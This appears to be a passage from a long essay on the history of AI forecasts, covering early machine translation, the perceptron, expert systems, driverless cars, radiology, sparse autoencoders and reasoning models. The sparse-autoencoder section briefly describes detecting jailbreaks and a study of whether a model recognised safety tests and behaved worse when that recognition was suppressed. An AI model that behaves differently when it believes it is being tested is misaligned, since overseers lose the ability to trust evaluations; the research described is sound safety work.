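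After eight years of work, Georgetown's machine translation system still needed human editors to make its output useful. Another system based on it translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The National Research Council's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966), which reviewed the field, cited the need for editing along with a test of how well people understood translated Russian documents. In physics, readers' comprehension was 29 per cent lower with raw machine output than with human translation, and 13 per cent lower after editing. In the earth sciences, editing reduced the gap only from 25 to 23 per cent.

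The committee also found little need for cheaper translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while edited machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words. ALPAC acknowledged that a pressing need might have changed its attitude. So its verdict was partly about the market for translation, where machines would have faced the same cheap competition even if the research had been going better.

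Victor Yngve, who led the translation research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that nobody could say when. He had written in 1964 that the field had reached a "semantic barrier" because a machine would have to understand what it was translating. Bar-Hillel had thought much the same obstacle was permanent, but Yngve's forecast has held up better.

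ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences alongside recent machine output and said the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996) argued in *ALPAC* that the comparison was unfair, since the 1954 system only had to translate sentences chosen for it, while the later systems had to handle unprepared text. The apparent decline came from moving to harder problems. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, wrote that small-scale experiments had proved "seriously deceptive" and that researchers could tackle the real problems only with larger grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

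American support then fell sharply, though it had already begun to decline. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, and projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had also ended before the report. The University of Texas project continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

### The Logic Theorist and Simon's predictions

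In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw described the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it also found a new and better proof of one of them.

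In a 1957 talk that he had written with Newell, Simon predicted that four things would happen within ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

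Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's reasoning. Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known calculations, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. He argued that computers could now handle ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. He warned that successful examples were still very few. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. These tasks are much more like solving a chess problem than drafting a sick-leave policy, so they were weak evidence that computers could handle ill-structured problems.

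Even the logic proofs were easier than they had looked. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang (1960) reported that his 1958 program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of which went to input and output. The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and had given up on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. Wang's program proved the first in about three seconds and the second in about six. Wang had a better method, though the difference in computers may also explain part of the gap.

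His program removed one logical connective at a time until only simple statements were left, and then checked whether the same statement appeared on both sides of the implication. By Theorem 2.45, if "P or Q" is false, P is false. In three steps, the program reduced this to showing that P implies at least one of P and Q, which is true because P appears on both sides. For this part of logic, the procedure always ends in a proof or a disproof, so it did not need heuristics.

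Another of Wang's programs took about an hour to prove about 85 per cent of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters. He was surprised that a fairly simple procedure could settle all the theorems in those chapters. *Principia* was a forbidding book, but its logic was low-hanging fruit for the right algorithm. Success with it was therefore poor evidence of how well programs would do in number theory, where no general procedure can settle every question. Wang was optimistic too, and thought machines might prove difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future".

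Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted that a computer would play championship chess within ten. In an email exchange about the prediction the following year (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is a reasonable defence of his view that computers could eventually reach that level, but not of his ten-year forecast.

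### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network that learned from examples. In 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a simulated version that learned to tell left from right after 50 attempts. The New York Times reported that a finished machine was about a year away, and Rosenblatt thought perceptrons might eventually make decisions and translate languages.

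A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When it makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights. It cannot learn some tasks, however long it trains. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ.

- When both inputs are 0 the total is 0, and the answer must be "no", so θ is at least 0.
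- When only one input is 1 the answer must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ.
- When both inputs are 1 the answer must be "no", so w₁ + w₂ is at most θ.

The second condition implies that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and the first implies that 2θ is at least θ. This contradicts the third condition, so no weights work.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied perceptrons that take a weighted vote of units, each of which examines a limited number of points in an image. They proved that once the image is large enough, such a perceptron cannot always tell whether the number of dark points is odd or whether a figure is in one piece. These proofs were much stronger evidence of a limit than a run of failed experiments would have been, because they covered every possible setting of the weights.

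But the proofs applied only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that adding layers could overcome this limitation, but not how to train such networks. Funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Interest revived in the mid-1980s, when researchers began to use backpropagation, a method that calculates how changing each weight in any layer would affect the network's error.

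### Toy worlds and combinatorial explosion

Other researchers worked in toy worlds, simplified settings with few objects and known rules. The best known of their programs was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It followed typed English instructions to move simulated blocks on a table and answered questions about what it had done. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. By the time Hillis joined it a few years later, the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

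One reason was combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. If a program has ten choices at every step, there are 100,000 paths five steps long and 10¹⁵, or a million billion, paths fifteen steps long. A computer that checks a million paths a second finishes the shorter problem in a tenth of a second but needs about 32 years for the longer one. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

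If a good heuristic leaves only three choices at each step, there are about 14 million fifteen-step paths, and the slower computer checks them in 14 seconds. The hard part is finding a heuristic that discards most of the choices but keeps the right one. A program can solve a toy problem without such a heuristic, so its success doesn't show that anyone has found one.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that the field had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives" and that combinatorial explosion would defeat its most successful methods on real problems. McCarthy replied, correctly, that AI researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, but they had not solved it. Lighthill, however, could not rule out that someone would find better heuristics. The growth in combinations is discouraging only if the number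 of choices stays high, and search eventually succeeded at chess.

After the report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to one of the histories Muehlhauser quotes. Substantial funding returned in 1983, when Britain responded to competition from Japan with the Alvey programme, which had £350 million for computing research.

### Expert systems

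Expert systems avoided much of the explosion by sticking to narrow subjects. Developers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". One of the first was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The sample was small, but the blind comparison with experts made this a much better test than the 1954 demonstration.

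Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that the program had no information about what a patient was, or that patients can die. He wrote that for a case of cholera it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic, which would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would be dead long before then. Researchers called such systems brittle because they could fail badly on cases outside their rules.

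The most profitable early system was XCON, also known as R1, which checked and completed orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, although other accounts give that amount as the total for six years. By 1988, Digital had 40 expert systems in use, while the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year. On the higher estimate for XCON, one system saved four times as much as DuPont's hundred. The companies differed and the figures are rough, but one would expect this gap if the first applications were unusually valuable and most of the others were not.

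The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan whose aims included computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The project produced computers that carried out logical inferences in parallel, but faster inference did not supply the knowledge those tasks needed. The project ended in 1992 without meeting its original aims.

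Some senior researchers had expected disappointment. At a 1984 panel, Roger Schank and others warned of an "AI winter", in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, said that researchers with more than about four years in the field felt a "deep unease" about expectations. The same year, Schank and Minsky told Fortune that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

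The systems were also expensive to maintain. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. Digital kept introducing new products, and because XCON could not learn about them from examples, people had to rewrite the rules. By the early 1990s even successful systems such as XCON had become too expensive to maintain. An expert system could need more work on problems it had already solved, and the more rules it had, the more work it took to keep it as useful as before. The models of solve rates in the previous section leave out this work.

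### How much was due to funding

In a 2008 editorial, the computer scientist James Hendler blamed the failure of expert systems on earlier funding cuts rather than an unavoidable technical limit. Funders had cut basic research in the 1970s, he argued, so a decade later companies had too few new ideas to turn into products. Expert systems remained brittle partly because the research that might have fixed them had not been done. If he was right, funding decisions mattered as much as technical limits, and the winter of the late 1980s is weaker evidence about how difficult AI is than it seems.

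From 1969, US law required DARPA, the defence research agency, to fund research with a direct military purpose, and by 1974 money for AI projects was hard to find. That year DARPA also cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon University. It had hoped for a system that pilots could talk to, but the team's program understood English only if the speaker used words in a particular order. Yet successful commercial speech recognisers later used technology the team had developed. The system fell short of what DARPA wanted, but it would have been wrong to infer that the technology had little potential.

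The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed researchers for promising DARPA too much. When they delivered less, he said, they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Funders then cut budgets because researchers had missed these unrealistic targets. The size of the disappointment depended on the promises as well as on the difficulty of the work.

Hendler's argument also has weaknesses. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American computing society's AI group almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, to 3,500, during what people usually call the first winter. Membership doesn't measure funding, but the field doesn't seem to have been running out of people to produce ideas. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer and historian of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". More money might not have fixed brittleness either. The Cyc project began entering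 everyday facts and rules into a computer by hand in 1984 and continued for decades, but it did not give computers general common sense.

I think Hendler's account is more useful as a warning about the evidence than as a full explanation of the winter. Funding cuts can turn a slowdown into a collapse, as happened in British AI after the Lighthill report. But technical limits made XCON expensive to update and MYCIN unsafe outside its subject, and those problems were visible while funding was still plentiful.

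### What people had actually forecast

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and traced many predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the usual lesson of these cases, that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and been wrong, was only partly true. Hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some leading researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. In 1967, for instance, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

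Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate the famous early AI forecasts. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The same article claimed that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although one historian wrote that it could barely manage straight corridors.

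Not everyone in the field was optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away, and 27 per cent expected it within 20 years. Lighthill wrote his report the following year, so many of the people whose funding it threatened may never have shared the hopes he criticised.

Muehlhauser found that the 1980s boom was mostly about commercially useful expert systems, not human-level AI. By the mid-1970s, most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. The collection of forecasts he used contained only three individual predictions of it made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The forecast that failed in the 1980s was that companies would find many more profitable uses for an existing technique, so the decade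 should not be counted as a second failed forecast of human-level AI.

Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful observer could have known better at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple function. In 1963 Shannon called research on neural networks important in the long run but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. Both judgements look very good now. Muehlhauser thought that with more than 40 hours of study, his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's than to Simon's, and that with less than 15 he might have been swept up in the hype. He admitted that he could not be sure, because he already knew how things had turned out. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out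 Shannon from everyone who was making guesses.

### Were these cases chosen because they failed?

Histories of AI winters are collections of disappointments, so they can't show how often early successes lead to disappointment. As an invented example, suppose that 30 out of 100 early successes lead to disappointment, and that historians write about 90 per cent of those 30 but only 10 per cent of the other 70. Readers will then hear about 27 disappointments and seven successes, and may conclude that about 80 per cent of early successes lead to disappointment, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Nobody has compiled the full list of early successes needed to replace these numbers with real ones.

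Simon's 1957 talk offers a small check because it listed research under way in translation, chess, engineering design, musical composition and pattern recognition before anyone knew the results. Computers now translate routinely, play chess better than any person and read printed text, and they are widely used in engineering and music. Most of these fields took decades longer than the optimists expected and often needed methods nobody had in 1957. On this evidence, the early enthusiasts were much better at choosing achievable goals than at predicting dates. Simon chose which fields to mention, though, so the list is not a random sample either.

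Deep learning is the most important counterexample. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in an annual competition to identify the objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. They wrote that faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results, and this extrapolation from an early success held. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4 per cent, though better network designs also helped. Over the following decade, larger networks and more data brought large gains in speech recognition, translation and text generation as well. Anyone who had expected progress to stall after 2012, as it did after the Georgetown demonstration, would have badly underestimated these gains.

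The 2012 result was better evidence from the start, because the competition's organisers had chosen the photographs, whereas Dostert's team had chosen its own sentences. But XCON had worked on real customer orders and specialists had judged MYCIN blind, and these fair tests did not guarantee further progress. The more important difference was probably how the methods improved. People had to write and revise an expert system's rules by hand, so the work grew with every extension. A neural network could improve with more data and computing power, and both were becoming much cheaper.

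## Case histories since 2012: driverless cars, radiology and interpretability

Neural networks kept improving after 2012, but several forecasts based on their success failed. Engineers and executives expected driverless cars to be in general use by about 2020, and one of the best-known deep learning researchers thought people should stop training as radiologists because software would soon outperform them. Researchers studying the internal computations of neural networks also found a promising method, but many later lowered their hopes for it.

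### Driverless cars and the forecasts for 2020

In March 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. None got further than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007 six finished the Urban Challenge, where they had to obey traffic rules among other cars on a disused air base. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009.

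In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he reached the legal age in four and a half years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

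The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Ordinary streets have both, along with many rare situations, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. A car that handled everything it met in a million miles of testing could still be far from ready, because it would have met only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Meeting 95 per cent of them would take about 30 million miles.

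### How much driving shows that a car is safe

Serious crashes are so rare that even a long clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a car has a chance F of a failure, such as a fatal crash, in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n, or about e^(−nF) when F is small. The 95 per cent upper bound on F is the value at which a clean run of n miles would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives nF = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the upper bound is about 3/n. A clean run of 60 miles, for instance, rules out only failure rates above one in 20 miles.

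Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

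Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then, with no deaths. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one. So when people were forecasting general use by 2020, they could not tell from the driving record whether the cars were close to safe enough. Language models have a milder version of the problem, since the tasks they complete half the time are much longer than those they complete 80 per cent of the time.

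The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Having an 80 per cent chance of showing that cars were 20 per cent safer than people would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that cars match the human rate.

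They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. The mileage estimates still hold, but the time estimates assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Waymo has more than 1,000 in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A forecaster who had treated the twelve and a half years as fixed would have wrongly assumed that effort stays constant.

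### Robotaxis in 2026

Early in 2023, Waymo announced its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to TechCrunch figures in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used state data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. That is more than twice the roughly 700,000 that Waymo (2023) reported for all its cities in most of 2023.

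The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Driverless-car companies must report even trivial contacts, but human drivers often report nothing, so the IIHS counted only crashes serious enough for a police report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* attributes 64 such crashes to Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small.

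Waymo's own figures, from over five times as many miles, are similar, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to get hurt. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California, according to Hubbard. These empty trips would exaggerate the advantage in injuries, but they cannot explain the 68 per cent drop in crashes.

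Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but its death rate remains unsettled. Its record includes a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. The robotaxi was not at fault, but the human death rate includes such deaths too. RAND's benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, whereas Waymo has driven mainly on city streets. Waymo has also changed its software along the way.

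Neither IIHS nor Waymo included freeways in these comparisons, and Waymo has had some of its worst trouble there. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, and started again in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic the following day. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

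Other failures look more like a long tail of rare cases. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes cars that passed school buses while children might be crossing, entered flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. But Waymo already knew about the problem with construction zones. Its June recall report described more than a dozen incursions, and its cars entered construction zones again after it had changed their software. Developers therefore have to collect rare cases and also find fixes that work in the next case.

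Total crash counts can mislead in the other direction, by making the technology seem to be getting worse when it isn't. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while crashes per million miles fell.

The forecasts for 2020 were wrong about the date and the scope. In November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas. Its cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and most people still cannot buy a car that drives itself everywhere. But anyone who decided in 2020 that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong.

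### Radiology: reading scans and doing the job

Geoffrey Hinton was one of the three researchers behind the network that won the 2012 image competition. At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, he said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on the competition's photographs than a person who had practised the task and got about 5 per cent wrong. Scans are images too, and hospitals have millions of them with radiologists' reports attached. But Hinton's advice depended on two claims: that networks would soon read scans better than radiologists, and that hospitals would then have little use for radiologists.

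Tests on images from new hospitals cast doubt on the claim about reading scans. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, a network could use the source of an X-ray as a clue to the diagnosis. Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not have exposed this problem.

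The software has since done well on narrower tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than those who did not, and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. The software marked suspicious areas and sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Hinton was therefore partly right about the models, although the trial did not test the software without radiologists.

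He was much further off about the job. A 2013 study by Dhanoa and colleagues found that radiologists at three Canadian hospitals spent only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also advised other doctors, supervised scans, carried out procedures and taught. If software took over all the interpretation and needed no checking, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many patients. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than 56 per cent, and cheaper, faster readings would probably lead doctors to order more scans.

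Radiology employment has grown. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, and also used hundreds of AI models. American programmes offered a record number of radiology training places the same year. By then US regulators had authorised more than 900 AI devices for radiology, so a lack of products does not explain the growth, although authorisation doesn't show how much hospitals use a device.

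Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his claim about models, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on his claim about jobs. The advice was also risky because radiologists train for about five years after medical school. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would have run short of radiologists in the early 2020s, whether or not the software was ready.

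### Interpretability and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network computes inside. At each step the network's state is a long list of numbers, its activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these patterns. It works as follows:

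1. An encoder turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, f, whose entries researchers call latents.
2. Training pushes nearly all the latents to zero for any one input, so that only a few are active.
3. A decoder uses the active latents to build an approximation of the original list, x̂.

Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λS(f). The first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) penalises the number or size of the active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept, and researchers can identify that concept from the texts that activate the latent.

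In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic used the method on a very small language model and found thousands of latents, many of which responded to recognisable things such as DNA sequences or legal language. It wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science, which amounted to a forecast that the same approach would work on them. In May 2024 its researchers extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activation, the model produced text saying that it was the bridge.

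### Google DeepMind's test

These demonstrations showed that the latents meant something, but nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare them with. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a more practical test. They reasoned that if the method was a large advance, it should already help with some task people cared about.

They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected detectors based on a few meaningful latents to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because those detectors would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

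The competing method was a linear probe, in effect a simple perceptron with the model's activations as inputs. Even on the unfamiliar requests, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. The best detector that used one latent could not even fit the training data. Detectors that used about 20 could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests, although the team had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

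The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, and it separated harmful from harmless requests very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such clues before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the test was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar flaws with simpler methods. In a post about that work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels admitted that they had repeatedly been misled by promising results. The gains disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong competing method.

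Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But they did not call the method useless, and they warned that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones.

### The replies

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested something else. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce better detectors, because a detector that relies on a few concepts does not necessarily work better in new situations. Another commenter noted that a linear probe is the natural tool for finding a concept that people have already labelled, whereas autoencoders are appealing because they might find concepts nobody thought to look for.

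Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons. Other practical tests had failed, the latents had many known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He wrote that it should not be so hard to find uses for the method if it were as good as people had hoped.

Marks agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should now be much less optimistic. He had never thought such an inventory was necessary, because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough and partial versions should be useful already. His objection is a good reason not to generalize from the experiment to every use of autoencoders. But the successes are still missing, and by his own standard they should have begun to appear.

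### A score that did not track usefulness

Researchers had mostly scored autoencoders on how accurately they reconstructed activations, how few latents they needed and how understandable the latents were. An autoencoder can score well on any of these measures without being useful. As an extreme case, Smith and colleagues imagined an autoencoder with 100,000 latents, of which 97,000 each respond to one pair of words, while the other 3,000 do all the reconstruction and are impossible to understand. In this case, 97 per cent of the latents are easy to understand, but the autoencoder explains almost nothing about the model.

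Later tests found the same gap in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs they tried accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that latents could be split into smaller parts, so they were not the basic units that some researchers had hoped to find. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

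Researchers still use the method for a more modest purpose, to suggest what to investigate. In 2025 Anthropic used latents to study whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests, and whether it behaved worse when researchers suppressed that recognition. This practical use doesn't require a complete inventory of the model's concepts. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. He was referring to the whole field rather than this one method, and the date has not yet passed.

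### Rare cases, wider tasks and poor measures

More of the same effort helps most against rare cases. Each extra mile gives a driverless car's developers a chance to find situations they have missed, which is why a fleet whose mileage grew from one million to 271 million could do what the early cars could not. Progress may still be slow, as it was on freeways, but a forecaster can track it by counting failures per mile.

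In radiology, that kind of count would have been misleading, because a network could have scored perfectly on every scan without taking over most of a radiologist's daily work. Forecasting employment would have required listing what radiologists do, estimating how much of it the software could take over, and allowing for growth in demand. With sparse autoencoders, even the score was doubtful, because a lower reconstruction error did not reliably bring researchers closer to anything they wanted to do. They may have been like Dreyfus's tree-climber, who measures progress towards the moon by height above the ground.

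People could have checked for all of these problems early on. The 3/n rule requires only a mileage and a published death rate, the Canadian study of radiologists' time appeared three years before Hinton's advice, and linear probes are older than sparse autoencoders and take less compute. These checks would have shown that the early results were little help in predicting when success would come, though the checks could not have predicted the date either.

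## Test scores and costs: the fast gains of reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, and scores on tests of mathematics and programming rose quickly. Several forecasters soon had reason to expect these gains to run out, because developers had been spending very little on the new kind of training and could not keep multiplying that spending for long. By late 2026 the gains had not slowed, though the best scores had been getting more expensive to achieve.

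### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pre-training. They then add reinforcement learning (RL):

1. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question or a piece of code that has to pass tests.
2. The model writes many attempts, each with its working.
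3. The program marks each attempt.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that working of the kind that led to right answers becomes more likely.

The training also teaches the model to make good use of longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's big lead in science and mathematics over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to this training rather than to a large increase in computation.

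RL is inefficient because a model may receive only one score for a very long attempt. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pre-training. RL works best on problems that a program can grade. Most benchmarks consist of such problems, so their scores may rise faster than performance on other work.

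### Why the early gains were cheap

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that performed about as well as o1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei explained why several companies could suddenly do this. To illustrate how training normally scales, he supposed that each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so that a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. But every company was still spending so little on RL that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to raise this spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

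*The promise of reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate that R1's RL stage cost about $1 million. At the time, leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training one model. Epoch AI expected much better results soon as companies increased their RL budgets.

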